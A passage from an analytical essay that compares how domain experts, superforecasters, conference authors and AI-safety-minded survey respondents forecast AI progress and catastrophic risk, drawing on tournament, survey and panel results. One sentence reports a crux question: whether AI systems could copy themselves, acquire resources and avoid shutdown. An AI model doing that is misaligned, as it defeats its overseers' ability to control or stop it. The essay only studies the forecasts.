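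The institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31.

| Group | Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
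|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the gap shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said that arguments from the project had not caused their changes. Eighty hours is far more than most conference authors have spent on the subject, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason these sceptics disagreed.

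The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point. Their disagreement was therefore not mainly about what AI would be able to do by 2030.

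The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage. The rest seems to have come from different habits of reasoning. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world has usually changed and wanted strong evidence for a claim as drastic as extinction. Concerned participants thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous enough that those who expected it to go well should bear the burden of proof.

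The project's results may not apply well to ordinary machine learning researchers, because the institute chose people with opposed views. ESPAI's median in 2024 was 10%, which is half the concerned group's final estimate and more than eighty times the sceptics', though ESPAI's question had no deadline. A typical conference author may be easier to persuade than someone whose initial estimate is one in a thousand.

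### The tournament's forecasts about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
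| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which for an event that happened is (1 − p)², where p is the probability someone gave it and a score of zero is perfect. For the Olympiad, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' scores 0.95. Averaged over the four results, the scores are 0.58 and 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

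The four results are also not independent, since the same improvement in language models raised all of these scores. And the experts' advantage may not have come from knowledge of AI. The tournament included questions about green technology, where the experts again expected faster change than the superforecasters did but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. If experts in every field tend to overestimate how fast it will change, their forecasts will seem well informed in a field that happens to be moving quickly.

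Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who share the safety field's typical views have also made forecasts that can now be checked. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 readers predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% of conference authors gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

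These forecasters are at best a rough substitute for a sample of safety specialists. Epoch AI describes their outlook as fairly common in the AI safety community, but most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% with professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

| Question | Value when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
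| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
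| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but predicted too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified and too little on OSWorld and especially Cybench. Their success on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far above its predecessors. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, but the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

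They did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, and public concern rose much less than they expected. They may have assumed that ordinary people would soon share their worries.

The survey also asked about dangers, using the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy level would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without specialist training. So a group with unusually high estimates of the chance of catastrophe underestimated one of the more concrete dangers. But OpenAI decides when to raise a level, so these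 questions also tested how well respondents could predict the company's caution.

Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. About 110 to 150 people gave usable ranges for each question, and they may have been more careful forecasters than the other respondents.

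This is a respectable record, but nobody put the same questions to conference authors or superforecasters at the time, so it can't show that worried people forecast better. The closest comparison is within the sample, where respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014 on the benchmarks and those who expected it later had 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI grouped respondents by their HLMI dates rather than their risk estimates, so the results don't show whether the most worried respondents were more or less accurate than the others.

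### Conference authors' milestones

ESPAI has included questions about narrower tasks since 2016, but its forecasts are harder to score. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once a top laboratory with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tries. A demonstration shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps long before, but the lack of one may mean that nobody tried. It is therefore much easier to show that a forecast date was too late than that it was too early. Nobody seems to have scored the complete list.

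A few forecasts have fairly clear results. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents expected AI to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Translation was about on time or a little early. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay at its release in late 2022, so the essay forecast was probably at least three years too late. The truck forecast is not yet due.

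The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028, and this forecast may also have been too slow. RE-Bench includes a similar task, and the best score at the end of 2025 was above the level of human experts. The tasks aren't identical, because RE-Bench gives the AI system some working code to start with.

Forecasters' revisions can also show how they judge earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, but 11 of the 32 moved later, even though ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys. Of the 18 tasks on the original 2016 list, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Conference authors evidently thought their predecessors had been too optimistic about most tasks, though not about AI research, the only one of the four occupations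 on the list that they now expected to be automated sooner.

Conference authors' clearest errors were predicting dates that turned out to be too late, while AI Digest's readers erred in both directions. This doesn't show that either group forecasts better, because the readers were predicting only a year ahead and had recent benchmark scores, while the conference authors were predicting up to a decade ahead.

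### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the forecasts are detailed and LEAP is due to run until 2028, it should eventually show which kinds of expert were most accurate.

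It won't do so for safety specialists unless the institute identifies them. The results published so far divide the experts into computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The policy group includes staff from both AI governance organisations, such as GovAI, and general think tanks, such as Brookings. In the first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Professional background seems to matter little on this panel, but safety specialists could still differ from everyone else in ways these comparisons don't show.

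The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one benchmark. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that by December AI would reliably complete software tasks 3.4 hours long, while its superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the Mythos preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

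In the same round, LEAP asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Together these figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens at all, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These dates are for agreement among panellists, which a respondent might expect to come years after AGI itself.

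Superforecasters have changed their views more in response to events than they did in response to debate. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap in nine months. The superforecasters now expect AGI and reliable eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts do, with median dates of 2047 and 2028, compared with 2050 and 2030.

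Their estimates of catastrophe are still lower. Catastrophe here means the same as in the tournament, that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Greek news site insider.gr gives the medians, drawing on a Bloomberg article.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly changed from the tournament's 2.1%. The experts' figure is less than half of the tournament's 12%, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament's AI experts often had links to effective altruism and LEAP recruited a much broader group.

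The panel's risk estimates do depend on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 2% chance of this catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The panel reasoned that faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt.

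### From benchmarks to extinction

Suppose someone trusts the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters equally before seeing any results. Averaging the two groups' figures for an AI catastrophe by 2100 gives about 7%. The experts gave about 2.5 times as much probability to the AI results that occurred as the superforecasters did. If those results count as a single surprise, the experts deserve 2.5 times the weight, and the average rises to a little over 9%. If they count as four independent surprises, the ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, and the average rises to almost the experts' 12%.

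People's accuracy about AI capabilities is some evidence of their accuracy about risk, because most arguments for catastrophe depend on AI becoming very capable. People who were surprised by AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in 2025 have some reason to doubt their expectations about what comes next, including the ones that made them feel safe.

But the calculation assumes that people who are better at predicting benchmarks are also better at predicting catastrophes. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the least accurate quarter. This evidence is limited because many of the 38 questions concerned energy or weapons, and with so few questions luck would hide a moderate link. Still, the best available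 data provide no support for inferring skill at predicting catastrophes from skill at predicting benchmarks.

People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and their crucial disagreement is over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards it. The LEAP results suggest a similar split over danger. Superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, but think catastrophe is half as likely. A mathematics score gives little evidence about whether AI systems will have harmful goals, or whether people will notice and stop them in time.

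Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity is extinct by 2100, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, a superforecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance will have given survival 99.6%, and an expert who said 3% will have given survival 97%. That outcome would favour the superforecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide policy because, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, these estimates do not come from a validated model or method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their criticism is fair, but it applies as much to low estimates as to high ones. The sceptics' 0.12% had no validated model behind it either,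 so the criticism is no reason to prefer the conference authors' numbers to the specialists'.

A more promising test is to forecast harms that are serious but survivable. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that we can observe smaller losses of money or life, and that these might tell us something about larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect such forecasts from AI models as well as from people (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much less accurate they are on unusual ones. The same difficulty applies to human forecasters.

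The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the domain experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result would again favour the experts on the speed of AI progress. LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage bears more directly on the dispute over danger. Unusually, the superforecasters' median estimate is higher than the experts', at 70% by 2050 compared with 62%.
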